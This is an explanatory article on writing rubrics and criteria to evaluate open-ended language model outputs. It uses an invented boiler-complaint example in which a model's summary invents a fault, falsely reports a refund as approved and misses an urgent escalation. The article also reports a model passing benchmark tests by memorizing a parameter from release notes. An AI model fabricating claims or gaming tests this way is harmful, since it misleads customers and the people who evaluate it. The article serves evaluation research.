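# How to define quality criteria for open-ended language model outputs

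## Why open-ended answers cannot be graded by exact match

Many tasks that people give language models have no single correct output. Examples include summarizing a long message thread, drafting an answer to a customer, and deciding whether a case needs a person's attention. Two good summaries of the same thread may not share a single sentence. Anyone who wants to know whether a model does this work well must first write down what makes an output good, precisely enough that someone else could grade by it.

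Each such requirement is a criterion, for example "The summary mentions every safety hazard in the thread." A rubric is the full set of criteria for a task, with their scales and weights. A rater is a person who grades outputs against criteria, and a model judge is a language model that does the same job. Model judges were rare in research before 2023. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 papers on natural language generation and found model judges in 46% of those from 2025 and human raters in 43%. Only 16% of that year's papers compared the judge's grades with people's.

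Software engineers have long checked outputs by comparing them with a stored correct answer. Open-ended text is harder to grade mostly because this method doesn't work for it.

### A test with one right answer

Suppose a programmer writes a function, `days_between`, that returns the number of days from one date to another. To test it, the programmer picks two dates, 3 March and 10 March, and works out the expected value, 7, without using the function. The unit test runs the function on those dates and passes only if the result is 7.

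```python
assert days_between("2026-03-03", "2026-03-10") == 7
```

This is an exact-match test. It suits the function because 7 is the only correct answer for these two dates. Grading takes no judgement because the programmer already decided whether the last day counts, so the test gives the same result whoever runs it.

Models that choose from a short list of labels can also be graded by exact match. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a spam filter with two permitted labels. Some of the test emails may be labelled wrongly, which is a real problem, but once the labels and the metric are fixed, any two evaluators will compute the same accuracy from the same predictions. Free text can't be graded this way, because the set of possible outputs is enormous and a reference answer is usually only one of many acceptable responses.

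### A boiler complaint

An invented case will make the difficulty concrete. A company that services boilers uses a language model to read customer threads. For each thread the model produces a summary for staff, a decision and a reply to the customer. The decision is either "routine" or "escalate", and escalation means passing the case to a person or a more senior team. One thread has two entries. The customer writes:

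> I have a Calder 24 boiler, and you serviced it on 3 March. Since Tuesday there has been a smell of fumes, and my daughter keeps getting headaches. I have called you twice and nobody answered. I want a refund of £120. I can take calls after 5 pm. I have been a customer for nine years.

A member of staff has added a note:

> Her refund request has gone to a manager.

The thread is the source, meaning the material the model works from. It contains eight key facts, which are the facts a reader of the summary needs, some much more urgently than others.

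| Importance | Key fact |
|---|---|
| Critical | A smell of fumes since Tuesday |
| Critical | The daughter's headaches |
| Important | The service on 3 March |
| Important | Two unanswered calls |
| Important | The request for a £120 refund |
| Minor | The boiler model |
| Minor | Available by phone after 5 pm |
| Minor | A customer for nine years |

Under the company's written policy, staff must escalate reports of fumes at once and may not promise refunds.

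The model returns this summary:

> The customer has smelled fumes since Tuesday. The boiler was serviced on 3 March. The technician left a seal loose. She has called twice and nobody answered. She has asked for a £120 refund, which is approved.

Its decision is "routine". Its reply to the customer reads:

> Hi there! Thanks so much for getting in touch! Great news: we will refund your £120. Have a wonderful day!

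The summary makes six claims, where a claim is the smallest statement that can be true or false by itself. Four of them (the smell, the service, the calls, the refund request) come from the thread. The fifth, a loose seal, appears nowhere in the thread. The sixth, that the refund is approved, contradicts the staff note, which says the request is still with a manager. The summary also omits the headaches. The case has gone into the routine queue with a cheerful promise that nobody was allowed to make, even though fumes and headaches together can mean carbon monoxide.

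Any careful reader can see that this output is bad, but it is hard to design a grading procedure that fails it for the right reasons and would also pass a good output.

### Comparing free text with a stored answer

The company could ask an experienced employee to write the ideal summary, then check whether the model's summary matches it exactly. The summary above would rightly fail, but so would a flawless one that opened with "Customer smells fumes" instead of the employee's "The customer reports a smell of fumes". A model is very unlikely to reproduce several sentences word for word, so nearly every summary would fail and the test couldn't distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

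Exact match can reject correct answers even when they are only a few words long. The usual first fix is to normalise both strings before comparing them, by lowercasing them and removing articles, punctuation and surplus spaces. Datasets also store several reference answers per question and accept a match with any of them. Both fixes are standard for SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) gives an example where they are not enough. One question asks for an instance of the travelling salesman problem that the passage mentions, and all three stored references contain the words "round trip through all sites in Milan". A model that answers "a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" is correct but scores zero.

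Even a small difference in wording can make exact match reject a correct answer. *Quasar* (2017), a question-answering dataset, reports that its human testers lost marks for typing "0" where the stored answer was "zero". In a comparison in *MDK12-Bench* (2025), "Option A is correct" fails to match "A", and "Obama" fails to match "Barack Obama".

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) sorts exact-match failures by cause. Answers that give the same meaning in different words account for 50.3%, questions whose answer is a list for 20.6%, and answers at a different level of detail for 15.0%. In about 14%, the question was ambiguous or the reference answer was wrong.

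Sekharan and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored an exact match on 86.66% of 10,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 85.21%. A model judge then reviewed the non-matching answers each model had given to answerable questions (599 from Gemini, 888 from Claude). When the judge was given only the reference answers, it accepted 41.2% of Gemini's answers and 35.5% of Claude's as equivalent in meaning. It accepted 94.0% and 95.3% as complete and supported when it was given the passage and question instead. When answers with equivalent meaning also received credit, Claude scored higher than Gemini, 92.81 to 91.67.

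These figures come from a single judge, so they measure how far its verdicts depart from string matching but don't establish which answers were correct. The judge rated most of the rejected answers as different in substance from the reference, because they added or omitted something, but as fully supported by the passage. If that is even roughly right, requiring an answer to mean the same as the stored one is also too strict, and it is better to check answers against the source than against one person's answer to it.

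Exact match also gives no partial credit, which *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) lists among its limits, along with synonyms, word order and date formats. A boiler summary with seven of the eight key facts would get the same zero as one about a different customer. Sekharan and colleagues also point out that a non-match establishes only that the response differs from the reference. An engineer who wants to improve the model needs to know whether the cause was a paraphrase, an omission or an invention.

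A common compromise is to try exact match first. In *C$^3$PO* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle several kinds of input, a program checks for a normalised exact match, and if it finds none, a model judge decides whether the output and the reference answer refer to the same thing. This works for answers of a few words. With summaries, almost every case would go to the judge, and asking whether the two are the same would be a poor test, since a summary can differ from the reference and be better.

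### Why counting shared words does not help

Another repair is to replace equality with a degree of similarity. The best-known score of this kind for summaries dates from 2004, when Lin, in *ROUGE*, proposed counting the word sequences that a candidate summary shares with summaries written by people. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. With one reference summary, ROUGE-N is

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{n-grams of the reference that also occur in the candidate}}{\text{all n-grams in the reference}}$$

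There was a good practical reason to use ROUGE. Lin estimated that even simple manual grading at one of the large summarisation evaluations of the time took more than 3,000 hours. ROUGE runs in seconds and gives partial credit, so one changed word does not reduce the score to zero.

ROUGE can score a sentence that contradicts the reference higher than one that paraphrases it. If the reference is "the manager has not approved the refund", the candidate "the manager has approved the refund" contains six of its seven words, so ROUGE-1 is 6/7, or 0.86. The candidate also contains four of the reference's six two-word sequences, so ROUGE-2 is 0.67. If the two sentences are swapped, ROUGE-1 rises to 1.0, because the candidate then contains every word of the reference. Against the original reference, the candidate "her request for money back still awaits sign-off" scores 0 because it shares no words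 with the reference, even though it is a fair paraphrase.

Lin knew that differences in word order could make the score misleading. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, since each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L, a variant based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, gives the first sentence 0.75 and the second 0.5. It doesn't help with the missing "not", because the shared words are already in order and the score stays at 0.86.

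Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators*, made the same complaint about ROUGE and BLEU, its counterpart from machine translation, and measured how well each tracked human judgements of whether two sentences are similar. The correlations were 0.47 for ROUGE and 0.31 for BLEU, while a language model they had trained for this task reached 0.92. However, *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) shows that BLEURT-20, a score produced by a trained model, also fails on negated sentences.

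In *RECOM* (2026), five models answered 11,528 questions from Reddit, and a program scored each answer by its overlap with the closest user reply. Answers paired with their own questions reliably scored higher than answers paired at random. But all five models scored between 21.09% and 22.63% on BLEU-1, and their order changed with the metric. Falcon3-10B led on BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L, and Qwen2.5-7B led on BLEU-4 and ROUGE-2. Someone choosing a model for the boiler company would learn very little from these scores. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review, describes overlap scores as useful where outputs are short or must follow a reference closely, which excludes most summaries and nearly all replies.

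Yang and colleagues find that ROUGE is still among the dominant automatic scores in summarisation papers. They attribute this partly to older datasets, which supply one reference per item and so make a quick comparison easy. They also checked 183 mentions of automatic scores by hand and found that only 21% to 36% (depending on the annotator) stated which quality the score was meant to measure. That omission matters more than the choice of formula, because a reader who sees a ROUGE of 0.86 for the boiler summary cannot tell whether the missing 0.14 was the customer's nine years with the company or the daughter's headaches.

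### What a program can still check

Some parts of an open-ended output have one right value or a clear boundary between right and wrong, so asking a rater or a model judge about them would be wasteful. Sebastian Raschka recommends taking the checks for these parts from the task itself: parsing and validating structured output, running generated code, and comparing numbers within a stated tolerance. Three such checks could be used in the boiler case.

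- Format: the output contains a summary, a decision and a reply, each in its own field.
- Length: the reply has no more than, say, 80 words.
- Decision label: the decision equals "escalate", which the company's rule on fumes fixes as the only correct value for this thread.

The model's output passes the format and length checks but fails the label check. The label check is a true exact-match test, as good as the one for `days_between`, and it catches the most dangerous error in the output, but it does not cover the loose seal.

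*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls any check that returns true or false an assertion, whether code or a model judge runs it. The paper gives length as an example criterion and conciseness as an example of a quality that is hard to put into code. The two are easy to confuse, but a 79-word reply can be padded throughout. Keyword checks invite the same mistake. A test that requires the word "fumes" in a summary would accept "there is no smell of fumes" and reject "she can smell exhaust gas".

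Code has this problem too, even though it seems ideal for exact tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real repositories. The model gets a description of a fault and must write a fix, and hidden tests decide whether the fix is correct. Three software engineers vetted each task before it entered the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found material flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them.

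In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one test file imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the description did not specify. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

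The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the rate across all 500 is probably lower. Even if every unaudited task were sound, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, would still be flawed. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Narrow tests can also reward memorization. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible as written. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. A criterion for the boiler summary would be too narrow if it required the phrase "carbon monoxide", and too wide if it required the customer's address, which is not in the thread.

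### Counting errors and measuring agreement

When most of the output can't be tested exactly, raters and model judges grade it, and interpreting their grades requires a few standard measures. For a decision with two possible values, the first step is to make a table comparing the model's decisions with the correct ones.

| | Correct decision: escalate | Correct decision: routine |
|---|---|---|
| Model escalates | True positive | False positive: a needless escalation |
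| Model treats as routine | False negative: a missed escalation | True negative |

The boiler complaint belongs in the lower left cell. Precision is the share of the model's escalations that were right, and recall is the share of the cases needing escalation that the model caught:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Suppose 20 of 200 threads need escalating, and the model escalates 25, including 15 of those 20. Precision is 15/25, or 0.60, and recall is 15/20, or 0.75. The model escalated ten threads needlessly and missed five that needed it. For text, ROUGE is a kind of recall, because it divides by the length of the reference, and BLEU is a kind of precision.

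The same set of answers can have a different recall depending on which ones the evaluator counts as correct. In the SQuAD experiment by Sekharan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had 3,937 exact matches on the 4,990 answerable questions, a recall of 0.79. Also counting the answers that the judge found equivalent to a reference raises recall to 0.85. Counting those that it found complete and supported by the passage gives a recall of 0.96.

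Graders, too, may disagree with each other, and the raw percentage of agreement flatters them. Suppose two raters each grade the same 100 outputs, each passes 80, and they give the same grade to 76. Agreement of 76% sounds respectable. But two people who each passed 80% of outputs at random would both pass an output with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they would agree 68% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

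$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.76 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.25$$

The raters' agreement is a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. Both raters passed 68 outputs, both failed 8, and they disagreed on the other 24. Of the 32 outputs that at least one rater failed, both failed only 8. The raters barely agree on what a bad output is, which matters if the purpose of grading is to find bad outputs.

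One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common the finding is, as *Understanding interobserver agreement* (2005) notes. If each rater had passed 50 outputs instead of 80, the same 76% agreement would give a kappa of 0.52. A low kappa can therefore reflect rare failures as well as a vague criterion, so readers need to see the pass rates next to it. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports recent criticism of how Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement and notes that Gwet's alternative has gained popularity.

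Kappa in this form also handles exactly two raters. For larger groups, for raters who each saw only some of the outputs, or for grades on an ordered scale where a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

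Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For the two raters above, $D_o$ is 0.24 and $D_e$ is about 0.32, which again gives 0.25. Social scientists commonly require at least 0.8 before relying on a set of grades, and treat anything below 0.667 as unusable.

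## Where the criteria for a task come from

Two raters can agree perfectly and still miss something important if it isn't in the rubric. They might agree that every boiler summary is short, polite and free of spelling mistakes, and never notice that one leaves out a child's headaches. Some criteria can come from documents and experts before the model has produced anything, but the rest tend to appear only when someone reads real outputs.

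### What a company can write in advance

The boiler company might start with the aim of "good summaries and replies". It can make this aim more specific by asking who reads each part of the output and what they do next. Suppose a dispatcher reads the summary and decides whom to send and how soon, while the customer reads the reply and may be deciding whether to stay in the house. A dispatcher who never opens the thread learns of a hazard only if the summary mentions it, so omitting a hazard is a serious fault. The omission would be less serious if dispatchers always read the thread too.

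Next the company collects its written rules and consults people who know the work. Someone who reads the policy would write the first two criteria below. A gas engineer might add the next two, and someone on the phone staff might add the last.

- The decision is "escalate" if the customer reports fumes.
- The reply does not promise a refund.
- The summary mentions every hazard and every symptom.
- The reply tells a customer who reports fumes what to do before help arrives.
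- The reply acknowledges earlier calls that nobody answered.

The model's output for the boiler thread fails all five, but none of them covers the invented loose seal, the summary's claim that a refund was "approved", or the reply's cheerful tone. Whoever wrote the rule against promising refunds had no reason to expect a summary that misreports a manager's decision. Rulebooks for people also don't usually forbid inventing a colleague's mistake.

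### Reading outputs and grouping the faults

Error analysis means reading real outputs, noting in plain words what is wrong with each, and only then grouping the notes into categories. A reader who starts with categories such as "accuracy" and "style" will sort faults into them and may not notice that several of the accuracy faults are the same fault.

Suppose the supervisor and the engineer read 60 outputs from 60 different threads. They write notes like "says a seal was loose, thread doesn't" and "says a part is on order, nobody ordered one", and put two notes in one group when a single requirement would catch both. The result might look like this (the counts are invented):

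| Group of faults | Outputs out of 60 | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| States a cause or event that is not in the thread | 11 | Every claim in the summary comes from the thread |
| Cheerful opening to a customer who reports danger | 9 | The reply to a customer who reports a hazard deals with the hazard first |
| Reports a request as already granted | 7 | The summary gives the status of each request as the staff notes do |
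| Reply promises a visit today, decision is "routine" | 4 | The reply promises nothing that the decision does not set in motion |

The first three groups include the output for the boiler thread. The fourth group came from other threads. People rarely predict this kind of fault, because a human who had just promised a same-day visit would not then file the case as routine.

How many outputs to read depends on how rare the faults are. If a fault affects a share $f$ of outputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ outputs is $1 - (1-f)^n$. Reading 20 outputs gives an 88% chance of seeing a fault that affects one output in ten, but only a 33% chance of seeing one that affects one in fifty. Even after 60 outputs, there is a 30% chance of not having seen the rarer fault. This is a good reason not to rely on error analysis alone. A missed gas leak may be rarer than one in fifty, and the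 company needs a criterion for it from the start.

### EvalGen and criteria drift

After drafting a list of criteria, people grade outputs and revise the list. Shankar and colleagues observed this process using EvalGen, a tool they built. GPT-4 reads the prompt given to the user's model and proposes pass-or-fail criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as a Python function or as an instruction to a model judge. While this runs, the user marks outputs one at a time as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the version whose results best match the user's marks. It then reports the share of bad outputs that the checks caught and the share of good outputs that they wrongly failed.

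The researchers first compared EvalGen with SPADE, an older tool that chooses criteria without human help. On 100 product descriptions, 49 of them bad, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones and SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On 84 extracts from medical calls, both tools caught only a third of the bad outputs, but EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five. The researchers both graded the outputs and picked EvalGen's criteria, so the comparison is probably biased toward their tool. Even so, having a person choose the criteria improved the result on only one of the two tasks.

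Nine industry practitioners tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. They used it to check a model that extracted up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Six had the tool suggest criteria right away, one wrote a criterion first, and two started by grading outputs. Both who graded first found it useful, and one said that grading had revealed rules that were not in the prompt. A participant who had not graded first said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

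The study's main finding is that people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also changed what an existing criterion meant. Two of them, for example, first failed any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to pass those in which *most* entities were proper nouns.

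Grading also showed that participants meant different things by similar criteria. All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags. One meant that the model should not extract Nike at all from a tweet containing "#Nike". Another wanted Nike extracted without the "#". EvalGen gave both the same check, a search for the "#" character, which suited only the second participant.

One participant twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks. It is better to change the criterion and regrade the earlier outputs, as teachers do when they amend a marking scheme halfway through a pile of essays. Otherwise, the grades from before and after the change measure different things.

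A study with nine volunteers and one short task can show that drift happens, but not how common it is or when it stops. Shankar and colleagues doubt that it ever stops completely, because a new model or prompt brings new kinds of output. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same drift among 12 practitioners who refined a model's scores for essays, résumés, products or patient records. Participants discovered their criteria gradually, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. Three of the researchers had also worked on EvalGen, so this isn't a fully independent replication.

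Their remedy is to compare cases before writing any criteria. In one of their examples, GPT-4.1 gave the highest severity score to both a girl with no breathing or pulse and an injured child who was making eye contact. Clinicians gave the second child a 2 out of 4. Comparing the two cases makes it fairly obvious which criteria are missing.

### What experts, users and models each contribute

Everyone in the EvalGen study was a developer. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria written by five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten lay people who had used a dietitian or a tutor, and five prompted models. The human participants each got three tasks in one field, such as advising someone on a breakfast cereal. They wrote criteria from the task description alone, then read three model answers and added or revised criteria.

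For the cereal task, one dietitian required less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and for protein. A lay participant wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition figures listed. GPT-4o's criterion called for a detailed assessment of the added sugars, which doesn't help a rater who doesn't know how much sugar is too much. Typically, experts supplied thresholds and professional standards missing from the task description, lay users cared about layout and plain language, and model-generated criteria mostly restated the task.

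People and models also reacted differently to the answers. When an answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered harmful, she added a criterion that ruled them out. The models wrote criteria for what the answers already contained and did not address gaps or errors. Some of the new criteria contradicted each other. One model's criterion required an explanation of the glycaemic index, while a dietitian's required leaving the term out. A teacher's criterion required a hint to stop after the first step, while GPT-4o's required the next steps as well. If a company merges such lists without settling the conflicts, it gets a rubric that no output can pass.

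Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before they see any output, then review outputs later if the budget allows. Lay users can contribute during the usability tests that most products already go through. Models can check that the rubric covers everything the prompt explicitly requires, and can help people turn a vague preference into a checkable statement. The boiler company would ask the gas engineer for criteria first, and later show real replies to a few customers and ask for theirs.

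The recommendation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The study did not measure whether any group's criteria lead to more reliable grades. Its models date from 2024 and got one minimal prompt, so it is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the company's policy and some examples.

### Drift or overfitting

The before-and-after design also raises a doubt about criteria drift, because all three groups often based their later criteria on features that the answers they read happened to have. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether the advice was easy to understand. Afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. Their criteria about asking the client follow-up questions fell from an average of 2.6 each to 0.6. The three groups' criteria also became more similar after they read the answers.

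The answers may have reminded the dietitians of something important, or the dietitians may have focused too much on what those three answers happened to contain. Szymanski and colleagues compare the second possibility to overfitting, where a machine learning model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. They ask how much of the drift is genuine, but they can't tell from their study.

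Fresh outputs could show whether a criterion is overfitted to the examples that inspired it. "The summary does not mention a loose seal" is clearly overfitted to one bad summary, and "every claim in the summary comes from the thread" is probably not. To test less obvious cases, the company would set aside outputs from threads that nobody used when writing the criteria, ideally including some from a different model. A person who has not seen the rubric marks each output good or bad and gives reasons. Raters then apply the new criterion to the same outputs. If the criterion is genuine, outputs that the first reader faulted for the same reason will fail it. If it is overfitted, hardly any outputs will fail it, or those that do will be ones the reader thought were fine. If the reader's notes describe faults that no criterion catches, the list is still incomplete.

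This test has two weaknesses. It can't show whether a criterion for a rare fault is valid, since 60 fresh outputs may not contain that fault. It also can't detect that a standard has been lowered. The practitioners who moved from "all entities" to "most entities" were adjusting to what the model could do, and fresh outputs from the same model would have the same weakness and seem to confirm the change. The only way to decide whether the lower standard is acceptable is to check what the reader needs, and a dispatcher needs to know about every hazard, no matter how often the model omits one.

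*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) recommends preventing overfitting by showing people varied examples of a task while they write criteria, so that the criteria do not become too specific. The recommendation follows a study of 15 practitioners who refined criteria for summaries, emails and answers to questions.

### Learning criteria from experts' comments

Experts often can't list their criteria on request, but many have applied them for years when commenting on other people's drafts. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, try to recover the criteria from those comments. A model reads the comments and writes a rubric that specifies when each criterion applies, what concern to raise and how it differs from similar criteria, with examples. The model then gets passages that an expert commented on and uses the rubric to predict each comment. A model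 judge scores each prediction from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the real comment. The model revises the rubric based on the results and the criteria behind each prediction, and the process runs for ten rounds.

The researchers set some documents aside for a final test. Averaged over nine tasks, predictions scored 2.90 with no rubric, 4.66 with the first draft of the rubric and 4.93 with the refined version. They scored 3.97 when the model was given similar past comments instead of a rubric. Scores on the training documents and on a separate validation set rose together, which is some evidence against overfitting.

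Only two of the nine tasks used comments written by people. The gains on those two were small, from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for student essays. In the other seven, a model had generated the documents, and the comments came from an existing rubric. These seven included the largest gain, from 1.18 to 7.43 in cybersecurity. A rubric must be much easier to recover from comments that were based on one.

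The learned criteria can still be useful to a human reader. For research proposals, the list grew from five to nine, and one of the new criteria covers literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. The boiler company could do a simple version of this by hand, since supervisors who correct draft replies have already written the notes needed for error analysis and someone only has to group them.

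### Letting a model write the criteria

Asking a model for the whole rubric takes much less effort than the other methods. Eight of the nine participants in the EvalGen study were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted, and one said the suggestions got them past writer's block. But people who are happy with the suggested criteria may not notice that others are missing.

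*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested model-written criteria more systematically, with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote criteria for four datasets (dialogue, news summaries, biomedical summaries and answers to instructions) and then graded outputs against those criteria. When the models were given only the task description, 67% to 92% of their distinct criteria, depending on the model, corresponded to one in the human rubric.

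The researchers also had models apply each other's criteria. When the others graded dialogue by Llama's criteria, they agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 to 0.81. On biomedical summaries, alpha was between −0.04 and 0.16, which is close to chance. Model-written criteria are not the only cause, because the models' scores also barely correlated with people's scores (0.30 at best) when the models graded these summaries by the human criteria. The models in this study are now old and may have been too weak in biomedicine to grade the summaries by any criteria.

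The 67% to 92% is a kind of precision, the share of the model's criteria that a human also had. Recall, the share of the human criteria that the model finds, looks worse. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best method for generating rubrics, which starts from high-level criteria that people chose, found 53.8% of the human criteria. Of the individual criteria that models wrote, 17.9% were of low necessity. In one example, the user asked for something infeasible. The human rubric required the answer to admit this, while the model's rubric checked for particular software libraries and so passed a misleading answer.

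*RubricRAG* (2026) describes a similar gap in medicine, where models caught the general intent but missed the finer clinical criteria. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised judging accuracy by an average of 27% on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers. The survey attributes this to models favouring surface features such as format and length and neglecting unstated requirements such as safety limits, which matter most for the boiler company.

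Overlap with a human rubric is a slippery measure, though. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, found that a combined score for precision and recall could fall from about 0.5 to 0.1 when they changed the definition of a matching criterion. They propose a more practical test. Take an answer, edit it as little as possible so that it passes every model-written criterion, and see whether it now passes more of the expert's criteria:

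$$Q = \frac{\text{expert criteria passed after the edit} - \text{expert criteria passed before}}{\text{expert criteria failed before}}$$

If an answer passes six of ten expert criteria before the edit and seven after it, Q is 1/4. The test also works in reverse, with edits that make the answer fail.

They ran it on 105 health questions, with three recent models writing the rubrics. Edits that made an answer fail the model's rubric usually made it fail many of the expert's criteria too. Edits that made an answer pass the model's rubric did little to improve its score on the expert's. Passing every criterion from Qwen3.8-27B brought no improvement, and passing every criterion from Opus-5 brought a small one. If this holds outside health, the boiler company could use a model-written rubric to detect when a new prompt has made its replies worse. But adjusting the prompt until every reply passed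 might not make the replies any better.

One way to improve a model-written rubric is to look for bad answers that pass it. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one model write a bad answer that satisfies every criterion, and another repair the rubric so that the answer fails. For example, an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia passes a rubric that checks only the capital. They tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The original rubrics scored the better answer higher 70.11% of the time and the repaired ones 77.09%, compared with 50% for guessing.

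Models judge rubrics more accurately by comparing answers written to fit them than by reading the rubrics alone. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) added a plausible but harmful criterion to good rubrics and asked two models which version was better. From the text alone, the models chose correctly 15% to 72% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark. When they compared answers written to fit each version, they chose correctly 65% to 91% of the time. The paper also proposes a test for unnecessary criteria, which is to write the best possible answer that violates the criterion, then edit it to comply. If the edit does not improve the answer, the criterion can be removed.

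The boiler company could attack its first list of five criteria by imagining a bad output that meets them all. In that output, the model might escalate the case, mention the headaches, tell the customer to leave the house, apologise for the missed calls and promise no refund, but also invent a claim that the technician left a seal loose. Before reading any real outputs, the company would then know that it needs a criterion about invented claims. It would still have to read some to find out whether its model makes that mistake once a year or in 11 of 60 outputs.

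## How a single criterion is worded and scored

"Every claim in the summary comes from the thread" is a better criterion than "the summary is accurate", but two raters could still apply it differently. If a summary says the customer "has called repeatedly" and the thread says she called twice, one rater may pass it and the other fail it. They may also disagree about whether to give a mark out of five or answer yes or no. Whoever writes the criterion has to word it to cover such cases and choose the scale before grading starts.

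### One grade, several scores or a list of questions

A holistic grade is a single score for the whole output, such as 2 out of 5. Analytic grading scores each dimension of quality separately, such as 2 for accuracy, 3 for completeness and 1 for tone. An atomic criterion is a yes-or-no question about one requirement, such as "Does the summary mention the daughter's headaches?" *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes this as having the grader answer "whether" rather than "how much".

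Like a ROUGE score, a holistic grade doesn't show the reasons behind it. Two raters can both give a summary a 2 while one objects to the loose seal and the other to the missing headaches. Analytic scores show roughly where the trouble is, but a 3 for completeness doesn't identify which fact is missing, and raters have to agree on what separates a 3 from a 4. Atomic criteria identify the missing fact but don't measure how well the summary covers each one. A summary could pass every question on the list and still not mention the fumes until its last sentence.

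Splitting a grade into separate scores does not necessarily make it more reliable. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), model judges came closest to human graders on a set of essays that needed only one overall grade. On another set, which needed scores on six dimensions, the best judge reached only 0.321 on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily. The essays also differed between the sets, so the number of scores may not explain the whole gap. Wording the criteria as detailed guidelines helped with the overall grade, but short keywords usually worked better for separate dimensions.

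### Pass or fail, or a scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the average scores given by 12 graduate students with those given by six models for the same 150 items on three scales. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if the two sets of averages were identical, was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100.

The type of task mattered much more than the scale. On the 25 summaries, the same three figures were 0.582, 0.463 and 0.567. People's average scores for summaries were very reliable (0.930), while the models' were not (0.573). A company that asks a model judge to rate summaries from 0 to 5 is therefore using a reasonable scale but still getting a weak measurement, at least with judges like these, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

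*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges agreed with experts more when each criterion had two possible verdicts instead of three. Nine experts and three model judges graded 303 research reports against detailed criteria, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Agreement was measured by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each verdict and averages the results. It was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three verdicts, and between 0.72 and 0.76 when "partially satisfied" counted as "not satisfied".

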